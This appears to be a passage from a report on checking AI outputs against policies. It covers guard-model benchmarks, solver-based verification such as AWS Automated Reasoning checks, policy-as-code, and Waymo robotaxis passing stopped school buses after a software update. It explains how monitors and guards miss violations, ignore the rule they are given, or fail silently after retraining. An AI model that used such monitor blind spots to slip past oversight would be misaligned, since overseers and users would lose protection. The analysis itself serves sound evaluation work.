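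Results for guards usually come as an F1 score, which combines the catch rate *R* (the share of violations that the guard flags) with the precision *P* (the share of flagged items that really are violations):

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as a percentage, and is high only if both *P* and *R* are high.

Kang and colleagues tested how well 19 existing guards cover real policies. They collected more than 150 policies, including the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and company codes of conduct, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They used language models to write more than 100,000 examples that break or respect those rules. No guard scored above 68 on the AI Act or above 82 on GDPR, and their errors were more often missed violations than false alarms.

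A guard is itself a model that its developer retrains, so a customer who upgrades can lose coverage they relied on, even if the new version is better at the developer's main task. On the AI Act, the F1 score fell from 48 for Llama Guard 2 to 37 for the larger version of Llama Guard 3 and 5 for Llama Guard 4. On GDPR, it fell from 64 to 33 and then 6, while on social-media messages it rose from 50 to 62.

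### Guards trained on regulations

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model directly on regulation. They started with 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators and derived 35 kinds of violation from them, with help from a language model and three financial experts. Language models then wrote questions and answers for each kind. Every violating question had a legitimate counterpart that looked similar, such as a question about how to *identify* fabricated accounts. The experts labelled 1,020 question-and-answer pairs for a test set.

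On the answers in that set, Llama Guard 3 scored 29, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 64 and the new 8-billion-parameter guard scored 85. In about 3% of the pairs, the question was harmless but the answer broke a rule, so a guard that checked only questions would have missed those cases.

The evidence that this guard can adapt to new rules is weaker. Dou and colleagues took ten policy documents from other sources and trained the guard further on questions that the model itself generated from them. Its F1 score on questions about those policies rose from 68 to 94. However, all 100 test questions were violations, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100. The two F1 scores correspond to catching 52% and 88% of the violations. The method also requires retraining the guard whenever the rules change, which is less convenient than editing a text.

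### PolicyGuardBench and a small guard for web agents

An agent can break a policy through its actions as well as its writing. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, PolicyGuardBench, which was first released in October 2025. It has 59,997 pairs, each with a written policy and a trajectory, the list of actions an agent took on a website.

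Wen and colleagues started with 733 trajectories from simulated shopping, mapping, discussion and software-development sites. They converted the raw browser logs into numbered steps, such as clicking a link or filling in a form. GPT-4o wrote two or three rules for each trajectory, for instance that the agent must not submit a form with mandatory fields empty. After removing duplicates and vague rules, they had 2,195 rules. They matched these with trajectories from the same and related parts of a website, which gave about 314,000 pairs. They then drew a more balanced selection from those pairs.

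People first labelled a sample of the pairs and set guidelines. A large language model then labelled the rest and referred doubtful cases back to people. In the final benchmark, 42.4% of the pairs are violations. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned PolicyGuard-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on part of the data and tested it on trajectories that were not in the training data.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Time per case (ms) |
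|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 4 billion | 90.1 | 87.6 | 22.5 |
| Same base model without the training | 4 billion | 69.0 | 53.5 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 89.6 | 87.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 90.5 | 88.8 | 305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | undisclosed | 89.8 | 86.8 | 1,238 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 42.5 | 59.5 | 165 |

The small guard was about as accurate as Llama 3.3 and nearly 14 times faster. The ranking of the top four models means little, because the differences between their scores are smaller than the uncertainty in the labels. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the benchmark on only 89.8% of them. Accuracy and F1 need to be read together, as in Llama Guard 3's row. A guard that flags every case in a benchmark with 42.4% violations has an accuracy of 42.4% and an F1 score of 59.6, so Llama Guard 3 must have flagged almost everything to get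 its scores.

PolicyGuard-4B was also fairly accurate on unfamiliar types of website. When Wen and colleagues left one type of site out of the training data, accuracy on that type averaged 90.8%, compared with 93.3% on the types included in training. Most of its errors were missed violations, often of rules that depend on several actions together, such as a spending limit that no single purchase exceeds. A running total in ordinary code, like the one Ray describes for money transfers, would handle such a limit exactly.

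When the guard checked an agent's actions before they took effect in a live simulation, the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a policy rose from 10% to 16%. The gain is much smaller than 90% accuracy might suggest, presumably because blocking a forbidden action does not give the agent a permitted way to finish the task.

### Whether the verdict depends on the policy

A guard that reads a policy should change its verdict when a relevant rule changes, and only then. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this in two ways. The first test rearranged the list of rules, which should make no difference. The accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to read policies, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary small model, lost about three points, and a version that reasons step by step lost none.

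Li and colleagues also deleted whichever rule an output had broken, so that the output now complied. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of these cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B and 82% for the reasoning version. The researchers conclude that the specialised training had weakened DynaGuard-8B's ability to use the policy it was given.

Reasoning in words therefore helps, but it took the small model more than eight seconds per case, too slow for a live chatbot. Li and colleagues propose the Latent Policy Guardrail, which compresses the reasoning. The full reasoning has three steps: work out what the user wants, select the rules that apply, and give a verdict with the numbers of any broken rules. A larger model wrote out this reasoning for 40,000 training examples. The guard, with 4 billion parameters, then learned to replace the first two steps with ten "latent tokens",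 internal states that it feeds back into itself without converting them to words. It writes only the verdict and the rule numbers as text. Li and colleagues also varied the policy list between training examples so that the guard could not learn to rely on a rule's position.

The guard averaged 84.5% accuracy and an F1 score of 77.9 across two benchmarks, compared with 76.7% and 68.2 for DynaGuard-8B, and took about three-quarters of a second per case. Nearly all of the improvement came from one benchmark, where the guard's accuracy was 97% compared with 82% for DynaGuard-8B. The guard had been trained on other examples from that benchmark. On the second benchmark, which included rearranged lists and deleted rules and most resembled the original problem, the guard was only slightly more accurate, at 72.2% compared with 71.8%.

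In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave the new guard a harder test by replacing the rule that a case had broken with one that permitted the same conduct. The guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it correctly identified the relevant rule's position in the list more than 90% of the time. It was evidently better at finding the rule than at applying it, so an auditor could be misled by taking a cited rule number as proof that the guard followed the rule.

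To rule out shortcuts, Sadhu and colleagues also built 200 sets of four cases by crossing two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days and the other to keep them for at least 90 days, while the company deletes them after 30 days in one scenario and after 400 in the other. Each scenario breaks one rule and satisfies the other, so a model can't work out the answer from the rule or the scenario alone. Guessing gets all four cases right 6.25% of the time. The Latent Policy Guardrail got all four right in 1% of sets, and a general-purpose model that had to answer immediately did so in none. When the same general-purpose model could reason step by step, it got all four right in 74% of the 40 sets it was tested on. The task is therefore solvable, but step-by-step reasoning adds the delay that guards are supposed to avoid.

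### Why high scores can hide this

Common benchmarks do not show the problem because their cases often reveal the answer. *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used a search agent to collect 106,009 real cases, such as enforcement actions and court rulings, under 74 regulations and company policies. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 88.6, averaged over permitted and prohibited cases, while Llama Guard 3 scored 28.2. These scores seem to show that small general models can apply regulations.

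However, Sadhu and colleagues found that many descriptions include the outcome, such as the size of a fine. They removed the outcomes and tried a simple program that checks only which words occur in a text. Without access to the rule, it ranked a violation as more suspicious than a compliant case 93% of the time. Three of the six other compliance benchmarks they examined had a similar weakness.

*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often five models changed their verdicts on these cases when the rule changed. Four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases with the rule in place, and deleting it changed 5% to 8% of their verdicts. Llama Guard 3, given the regulation in place of one of its own categories, changed about 1% of its verdicts and was right only 51% of the time. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before deciding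 did not reliably help, and made one of them slightly worse.

These results don't prove that the models ignore rules. If a description makes a violation obvious, a careful human reader would give the same verdict without the rule. The prompts also cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may have removed the important part. Sadhu and colleagues separately examined the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it, and found that substituting an unrelated rule changed at least 73% of the verdicts. This is only limited evidence that the models use the rules, because they had selected those cases for being sensitive to the rule.

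After a rule changes, the most useful test cases for a guard model are those the change reclassifies. Suppose a new law cuts the time a bank may keep certain records from 90 days to 30. A record kept for 60 days was lawful before and is unlawful now. If the guard's verdict on such records does not change when the bank updates its policy, the guard is still enforcing the old rule. A record kept for 400 days is a weaker test because it breaks both rules. A guard that flags whatever sounds like a violation will still catch it, and the bank may wrongly conclude that the guard is applying the new policy.

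### Missed violations and blocked answers

Kumar and colleagues claim that a safer guard must be slower or block more good answers. To test this, they compared commercial and open guards on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble them. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had an F1 score of 1.00 on one set of harmless requests but only 0.01 on one set of harmful ones, so it let almost everything through. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to reason step by step, scored 0.99 on the same harmful requests but 0.86 on the harmless ones, and took about eight seconds per request. The researchers' own company's product scored 0.90 and 0.92 in about a twentieth of a second, but an independent tester should confirm this result.

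Most guards produce a score, and when a company lowers the threshold for blocking, the guard catches more violations but also blocks more good answers. This trade-off may not hold across all guards, since better training can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69% to 90% without making the model slower.

How much each kind of mistake matters depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that break the policy before the guard acts. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs and 1% of them break the policy. The guard catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the other outputs. The company then retrains the chatbot, and 3% of the new model's outputs break the policy, while the guard's two rates stay the same.

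| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that break the policy | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Violations blocked | 9,500 | 28,500 |
| Violations that reach users | 500 | 1,500 |
| Good outputs blocked | 19,800 | 19,400 |
| All blocked outputs | 29,300 | 47,900 |
| Share of blocked outputs that broke the policy | 32% | 59% |

Before retraining, two out of three blocked outputs were good, even though the guard wrongly blocked only 2% of good outputs. Good outputs were so common that this 2% outnumbered all the real violations. Customers would notice the wrongly blocked outputs, and the company would be under pressure to make the guard more lenient.

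A reviewer can't detect the threefold rise in violations that reach users from any single verdict, because the base rate of violations is a property of the outputs as a whole. Some of the guard's statistics improve, since the share of its blocks that are correct rises to 59% and it blocks slightly fewer good outputs. A team that judged the guard by complaints about wrongly blocked answers would think it was working well.

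The guard would have to catch 98.3% of violations to bring the number missed back to 500. If the company did this by lowering the threshold, and that raised the share of good outputs blocked from 2% to 5%, the guard would block 48,500 of them instead of 19,400. The company may well spend less by fixing the chatbot.

### Why the catch rate may fall too

The example assumes that the guard catches 95% of violations from both models. That figure comes from a test on a particular set of outputs, and the retrained model may write differently. It may give longer answers, use another format or phrase forbidden advice more cautiously. Such changes are a distribution shift for the guard, even if its parameters and the policy have not changed.

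*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the reliability of guards varied considerably with the model that had written the response. It suggests that training data is part of the reason. The developers of Aegis-Guard used responses from Mistral models and Meta used responses from its own Llama models, while guards trained on data from a wider range of models handled the variety better. Dou and colleagues collected answers from a dozen models, including some without safety training. If a company expects to retrain its chatbot often, it has good reason to ask which models' outputs a guard was trained on before choosing one.

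Changes around the model can have a similar effect. Many chatbots now search documents and add the results to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared five guards' verdicts on harmful requests with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added. On average, the passages changed 11% of verdicts on the requests and 8% of verdicts on the responses. Of the changed verdicts on requests, 72% had been correct before. If the bank adds document search in the same release as a retrained chatbot, and the guard also sees the documents, the guard's old catch rate may no longer apply.

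One alternative to a separate guard is a detector that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu and colleagues built such a detector. After the model was fine-tuned, they recalibrated the detector with only ten labelled pairs of examples and almost no loss of performance. But its verdicts depended as little on the written rule as the verdicts of the guards they tested. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that uses a vendor's hosted model usually lacks.

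A falling catch rate is hard to see from the number of blocked outputs. In the example, suppose the catch rate dropped from 95% to 33% after retraining. The guard would block 9,900 violations and 19,400 good outputs, or 29,300 in total, the same as before. But 20,100 violations would reach users, forty times the original number. This drop is extreme, but smaller ones can also partly offset the rise in blocked outputs that would otherwise have alerted the company.

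The company therefore has to measure the catch rate again on the new model's outputs, by having people label a sample taken before the guard removes anything. To estimate a catch rate of about 95% to within two points, it needs roughly 460 violations. If 1% of outputs are violations, finding that many means labelling about 46,000 randomly chosen outputs. Using prompts that tend to produce violations greatly reduces the labelling, but the resulting catch rate may not hold for ordinary traffic, and the company still needs a random sample to estimate how often violations occur.

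## Policies translated into logic and checked by a solver

A guard model that reads a policy as text may give the same verdict even after the relevant rule changes. Software that translates the policy into logic avoids this problem because it calculates each verdict from the rules. If a lender edits a limit, the verdicts on loans near that limit change too.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, made such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks, generally available in August 2025. A language model first turns a policy document into variables and logical rules. When a chatbot answers a customer, several language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver, a program that carries out logical deduction, works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither. The deduction is exact, but both translations depend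 on language models, which make mistakes.

### What a solver does

A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. For example, "*a* and not *b*" is satisfiable because it is true when *a* is true and *b* is false, but "*a* and not *a*" is unsatisfiable. With two variables, a person can try all four combinations of true and false. Each additional variable doubles the number, so 300 variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can usually avoid trying them all because a contradiction among a few variables rules out every combination that contains it. AWS uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which also handles numbers, so a variable can be a loan amount or a percentage.

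The same technique can prove that a claim follows from a set of rules. Let *M* stand for the rules, *P* for the facts in the conversation and *C* for the chatbot's claim. The claim follows if *M*, *P* and "not *C*" cannot all be true together. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at AWS, define the main verdicts this way:

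- Valid: the rules and facts rule out "not *C*".
- Invalid: the rules and facts rule out *C*.
- Satisfiable: *C* and "not *C*" are both possible, so the rules leave the claim open.
- Impossible: the facts contradict the rules, whatever the claim.

The service checks for the Impossible case first. A contradiction logically implies every claim, so without this check, any claim about such a case would come out as Valid.

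### A loan rule with one exception

Suppose a lender's policy reads: "A loan of up to 80% of the property's value is eligible. A loan above 80% is not eligible, except that an insured loan is eligible up to 95%." A translation might use the variables *ltv* (loan-to-value, the loan as a percentage of the property's value), *insured* and *eligible*, with three rules:

1. If *ltv* ≤ 80, then *eligible*.
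2. If *ltv* > 80 and not *insured*, then not *eligible*.
3. If *ltv* ≤ 95 and *insured*, then *eligible*.

| Facts in the conversation | Chatbot's claim | Can it be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, not insured | Eligible | Yes | No | Valid |
| 90%, not insured | Eligible | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 90% | Not eligible | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| 97%, insured | Not eligible | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

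When the verdict is Satisfiable, the service returns one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. For the 90% loan with no mention of insurance, the two scenarios differ in whether the customer has insurance. The chatbot can ask the customer about insurance or add the condition to its answer.

The scenarios for the insured loan at 97% differ only in whether the loan is eligible, so no further fact about the customer would settle the question. The rules don't decide this case, because rule 2 covers only uninsured loans and rule 3 applies only up to 95%. A human reader would take the policy to refuse the loan, because the exception stops at 95%. The lender needs a fourth rule: if *ltv* > 95, then not *eligible*.

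If the translation had instead left "not *insured*" out of rule 2, rules 2 and 3 would contradict each other on an insured loan at 90%, and the verdict would be Impossible. An and colleagues found this problem when they translated Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation did not link the exceptions to the rule. When a test answer allowed a refund for a passenger denied boarding, the service returned Impossible and listed the two conflicting rules.

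A solver can also find consequences that a language model misses. An and colleagues describe a senior who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. The usual price is $35.75 after a 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and tax, so a chatbot answers that the senior doesn't have enough money. However, visitors can buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, but the solver found that a senior who buys $15 of credits for $9 pays only $35.34 in total. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

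### How the translation can go wrong

A language model builds the rules by working through the document passage by passage, and the software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. The software looks for contradictions and unused variables, and shows the rules in structured English so that non-specialists can review them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from.

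Even with such help, people may miss errors. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied how people review changes to access policies, the rules for who may use a company's cloud resources. On the hardest part of the review, people were right 39% of the time unaided and 93% with a tool that summarised which requests the policy allowed.

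Translating the chatbot's answers can also go wrong. AWS calls the written description of each variable the most important factor in accuracy. If a variable counts months of employment and its description doesn't mention the unit, a model may fail to convert "2 years" into 24. In the loan example, a model might record a 90% loan as 0.9. Since 0.9 is less than 80, rule 1 would make the loan eligible, and the solver would approve an uninsured loan well over the limit without making a logical error.

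The service has three language models translate each answer independently. By default, it gives a definite verdict only if all three translations agree in meaning, and otherwise reports that the translation is ambiguous. But models can make the same mistake. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from AWS, studied 20 security requirements for which experts judged the translations. For five of the requirements, choosing the most common translation produced a formula that was too weak.

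Another safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and then into logic again, and use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett describe this method in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* and test it on two Texas legal codes. Equivalence is some evidence of a good translation, but the check can miss a mistake in the first translation if the later steps reproduce it.

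A Valid verdict covers only what the variables express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to block or rewrite the answer.

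Like other checks on single outputs, the service also cannot detect patterns across many outputs. A retrained chatbot could mention the insurance exception mostly to customers from one group, and the service would still label every answer Valid.

### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the blog post that announced the service, does not name the data behind the figure in its title. An and colleagues do report a result above 99%, but for a measure they call soundness:

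soundness = 1 − (number of wrongly approved answers) / (number of all answers tested).

The test was based on ConditionalQA, a public dataset of questions about policy documents with answers by human annotators. Faulty answers were created by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or combining contradictory statements. The test had 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve. Three runs gave 1,689 decisions.

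| | Correct answers | Answers it should not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Judged Valid | 169 | 10 |
| Any other result | 962 | 548 |
| Total | 1,131 | 558 |

Soundness was 99.4%, but the service approved only 15% of the correct answers. Its accuracy, the share of all answers it correctly classified as Valid or not Valid, was 42%. On this test, soundness would be 100% for a check that approved nothing and 67% for one that approved everything. An and colleagues acknowledge that a check can raise its soundness by abstaining, and they also report the share of correct answers approved.

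In all, 89% of decisions ended without approval. In five of these, the service returned an error instead of a verdict. The paper does not divide the rest into contradicted claims, open claims and failed translations, so the share of answers without a definite verdict is unknown.

Ten of the 179 approvals (5.6%) were wrong. As with a guard model, this share depends on how often the chatbot's answers are faulty. It would be about 1.3% if 10% of answers were faulty, and about 4.9% if retraining raised that to 30%.

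Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge with extended reasoning and no solver, approved 55% of the correct answers. Its approvals were right 93% of the time, compared with 94% for AWS's solver-based service. The service wrongly approved 10 answers, compared with Claude's 49, but mostly because it approved far fewer answers overall. An and colleagues argue that in regulated industries a false approval is much worse than sending an answer to a human. A lender may disagree if its staff would have to handle most of the answers.

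The main test used rules that nobody had corrected, but reviewing the rules helps. For the Ryanair policy, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers that the service approved from 25% to 45% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But the test had only 18 answers that the service should have rejected, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. Only about a third of the test cases were held out of the review.

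A company can also feed the solver's findings back to the chatbot so that it can revise its answer. With reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. Revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. In a separate experiment with up to ten rounds, An and colleagues measured soundness of 90% or 94%, but they used other automated judges as the reference, and those judges make many mistakes themselves. Checking is also slow, taking 5 to 15 seconds per check on average.

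All these figures come from AWS's own researchers. Independent tests of the service with published results seem to be lacking.

### What happens after an update

The solver has its clearest advantage over a guard model when the lender updates the rules. Suppose the legal limit for insured loans falls from 95% to 90%. The lender has to change both rule 3 and the new rule 4. If it changes only rule 3, no rule covers an insured loan at 93%, and the verdict on it becomes Satisfiable. If it changes only rule 4, the two rules contradict each other and the verdict becomes Impossible. The solver therefore exposes either partial edit, but it cannot detect a change in the law if the lender updates neither rule.

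Retraining the chatbot does not change the rules, but the new model may phrase its answers differently. The lender will see more ambiguous results if the translating models' outputs then differ more often, but nothing unusual if all of them mistranslate a new phrase in the same way.

An and colleagues expect the service to improve as language models do, which means that AWS will also have to update or replace the models that do the translation. A lender can freeze its rules by deploying a numbered version of the policy, but a new translation model could still change the verdict on an identical answer.

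AWS lets customers save tests and run them again after editing a policy. The lender has just as much reason to rerun them after retraining its chatbot, and at regular intervals in case the translator has changed. The tests should include questions and answers in the current chatbot's wording. The service can also generate test cases from the rules, and a solver guarantees the correct result for each, but these cases test only the rules, not the translation of ordinary language into logic.

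### Engines that check structured requests

A company can avoid translating each answer by checking structured data instead of prose. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program, receives a request as named fields, such as an *ltv* of 90 and *insured* set to false, and evaluates them against rules written in code. Programmers call this approach policy-as-code. No language model interprets the request, so retraining one cannot change how the program processes it. The fields can still be wrong, for instance if someone has overvalued the property.

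Such engines suit AI agents because an agent's request to use a tool is already structured. Language models can help write the rules in advance. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's written instructions into Cedar, a policy language. Ordinary software checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a language model judges whether it matches the original instructions. A separate engine then enforces the finished rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that also takes the agent's history into account and comes with a mathematical proof, which holds only relative to the formal rules and to inputs the system trusts.

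On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that applies automated reasoning to agents. Greenlight looks for gaps and conflicts in a customer's rules, including combinations of access rights that would allow an unintended action, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026). *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS promises companies will need to test each rule only once. A proof can cover every case that the logical rule describes, but it can't show that the rule matches what the company intended. The company has to check that match again whenever its intent changes.

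### Law written as code

Some researchers write the law as code without using a language model. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for this purpose, which its designers have applied to French tax and benefits law. The code stays close to the legal text so that lawyers can check it against the law.

In Catala, as is usual in statutes, a general rule applies unless an exception overrides it. In the loan example, the general rule would be to refuse every loan above 80%, and the exception would allow insured loans up to 95%. An insured loan at 97% falls outside the exception, so the general rule applies and the gap doesn't arise.

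Writing law as code also reveals ambiguities that readers of the text may not notice. If a benefit starts one month after 31 January, it could start on the last day of February or on 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) reports that Catala's original date software caused such problems. The new version lets programmers specify how to round a date wherever the law or an accepted interpretation settles it. For other cases, the software tries to prove that the choice of rounding doesn't affect the result. If the results differ, someone with legal authority has to decide which date applies.

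### Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate"

The ambiguity in date rounding has only a few possible answers. Lawyers call a term open-textured if it has clear cases but no definition that settles every case in advance. For example, a year is clearly "reasonable notice" of a higher interest rate and an hour is not, but whether ten days is enough may depend on the customer, the product and what courts have decided in similar cases.

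A programmer can add a variable called *noticeIsReasonable* and write exact rules that use it, but someone or something still has to decide whether the variable is true. In AWS's service, the language models that translate the answer would decide this. The guarantee then depends on a judgement that could be wrong, as in Ray's example of a policy on personal data. AWS advises customers to start from documents with unambiguous rules.

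A common reply is that a firm can encode its own stricter reading, such as "at least 30 days' notice". Acar and Goldweber make this idea precise, using the example of a requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated". This might mean that both computers must present certificates, or that any valid credential will do. Every request that satisfies the first reading also satisfies the second. A formula is safe to enforce if the intended rule allows everything the formula allows, even if the rule also allows some things the formula forbids.

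The firm must still know that its reading is strict enough. A 30-day rule is safe only if no court would require 45 days. Reading a word narrowly can also weaken a rule, as when a lender may not lend to people in "serious financial difficulty" and a narrow reading of "serious" allows more loans. For some duties, no fixed rule is stricter than the law in every case. A three-month payment break might be appropriate support for one struggling borrower but leave another deeper in debt.

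A stricter reading also rejects lawful conduct and, like the earlier filter for proof of income, may lower the adverse impact ratio. For example, if the lender cuts its limit for insured loans from 95% to 90% to be safe, it will turn away borrowers with small deposits, who may be more common in a protected group.

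## Waymo's robotaxis and the duty to stop for school buses

The duty to stop for a school bus needs much less interpretation than a word like "reasonable". In Texas, traffic in both directions must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or a stop sign, according to the local news outlet Community Impact. The exception is a bus on the opposite side of a divided highway. This is a per-output rule, and a video of the encounter is usually enough to tell whether a car broke it.

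Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. During the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and continued to do so after the company updated the software to prevent it.

### From Atlanta to a second federal inquiry

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street while the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and considers earlier similar incidents likely.

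Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had better records than most because all 519 of its buses carry cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police review it and mail a citation to the car's owner if they find a violation. On 20 November the district wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused.

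Five of the 19 violations took place after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district about software updates. They are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo did not finish installing the new software until 17 November. A twentieth violation, on 1 December, is stronger evidence. Waymo filed a recall, number 25E-084, on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so none had to go back to a workshop.

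In early December the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for tests. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations in total. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation on 23 January, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

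In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It is examining whether the remedy was adequate, since most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March, and notes that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by early December.

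### What the August software release changed

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software had long included a feature that keeps cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. In the corrected version, staying stopped for the school bus takes precedence over clearing the way.

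On Waymo's account, then, an earlier update to one part of the software introduced the fault by altering the behaviour of another part. The feature for priority vehicles was not new, and Waymo mentions no change to the way its cars handled school buses.

Nobody outside Waymo can say whether this was retraining. Companies often use machine learning to predict what other road users will do, but the filing mentions only "changes to the method". The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) reports that Waymo describes its system as a mixture of separate modules and end-to-end learning, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told The Verge that the incidents had the hallmarks of a change of architecture. Phil Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist, speculates similarly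 in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Both infer this from the cars' behaviour.

The August release also explains only some of the violations. Waymo told NHTSA that it had linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The district had counted 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven must have had another cause. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the district's count starts in the first week of classes in August. Most cars got the new release about a month later. Koopman adds that in many of the videos the car never visibly slows or stops, which hardly fits a fault that makes a waiting car set off too early.

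Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony* that the company evaluates its system in 12 ways, including simulation and driving on closed courses. A board of Peña, the chief product officer and one of the chief executives must review the results before any software update goes out. The August release presumably passed this review. No regulator had to approve it in advance, whereas the FDA does approve planned updates to some medical devices in advance. Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the last car received the correction eight weeks later.

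### How a correct rule can fail

A programmer might write the rule for school buses as "if a school bus has stopped ahead, its signals are active and the road is not divided, stop and wait". The rule is correct, and a solver that checked it would find no errors, but the software has to estimate from sensor data whether each condition is true. Suppose it recognises the bus in 99.9% of encounters, reads the signals correctly in 99.5% and identifies the type of road correctly in 99.9%. If the errors are independent, all three judgements are right in about 99.3% of encounters. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would pass about seven of them illegally, even though it applied the rule every time.

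A monitor inside the car may also miss the violation. If the software has wrongly classified the bus's signals as inactive, it will treat driving on as legal, and the car's log will show no violation. The cameras on Austin's buses could show what had happened because they did not depend on the car's perception. The Verge suggests that similar incidents elsewhere may have gone unrecorded because the buses had no such cameras.

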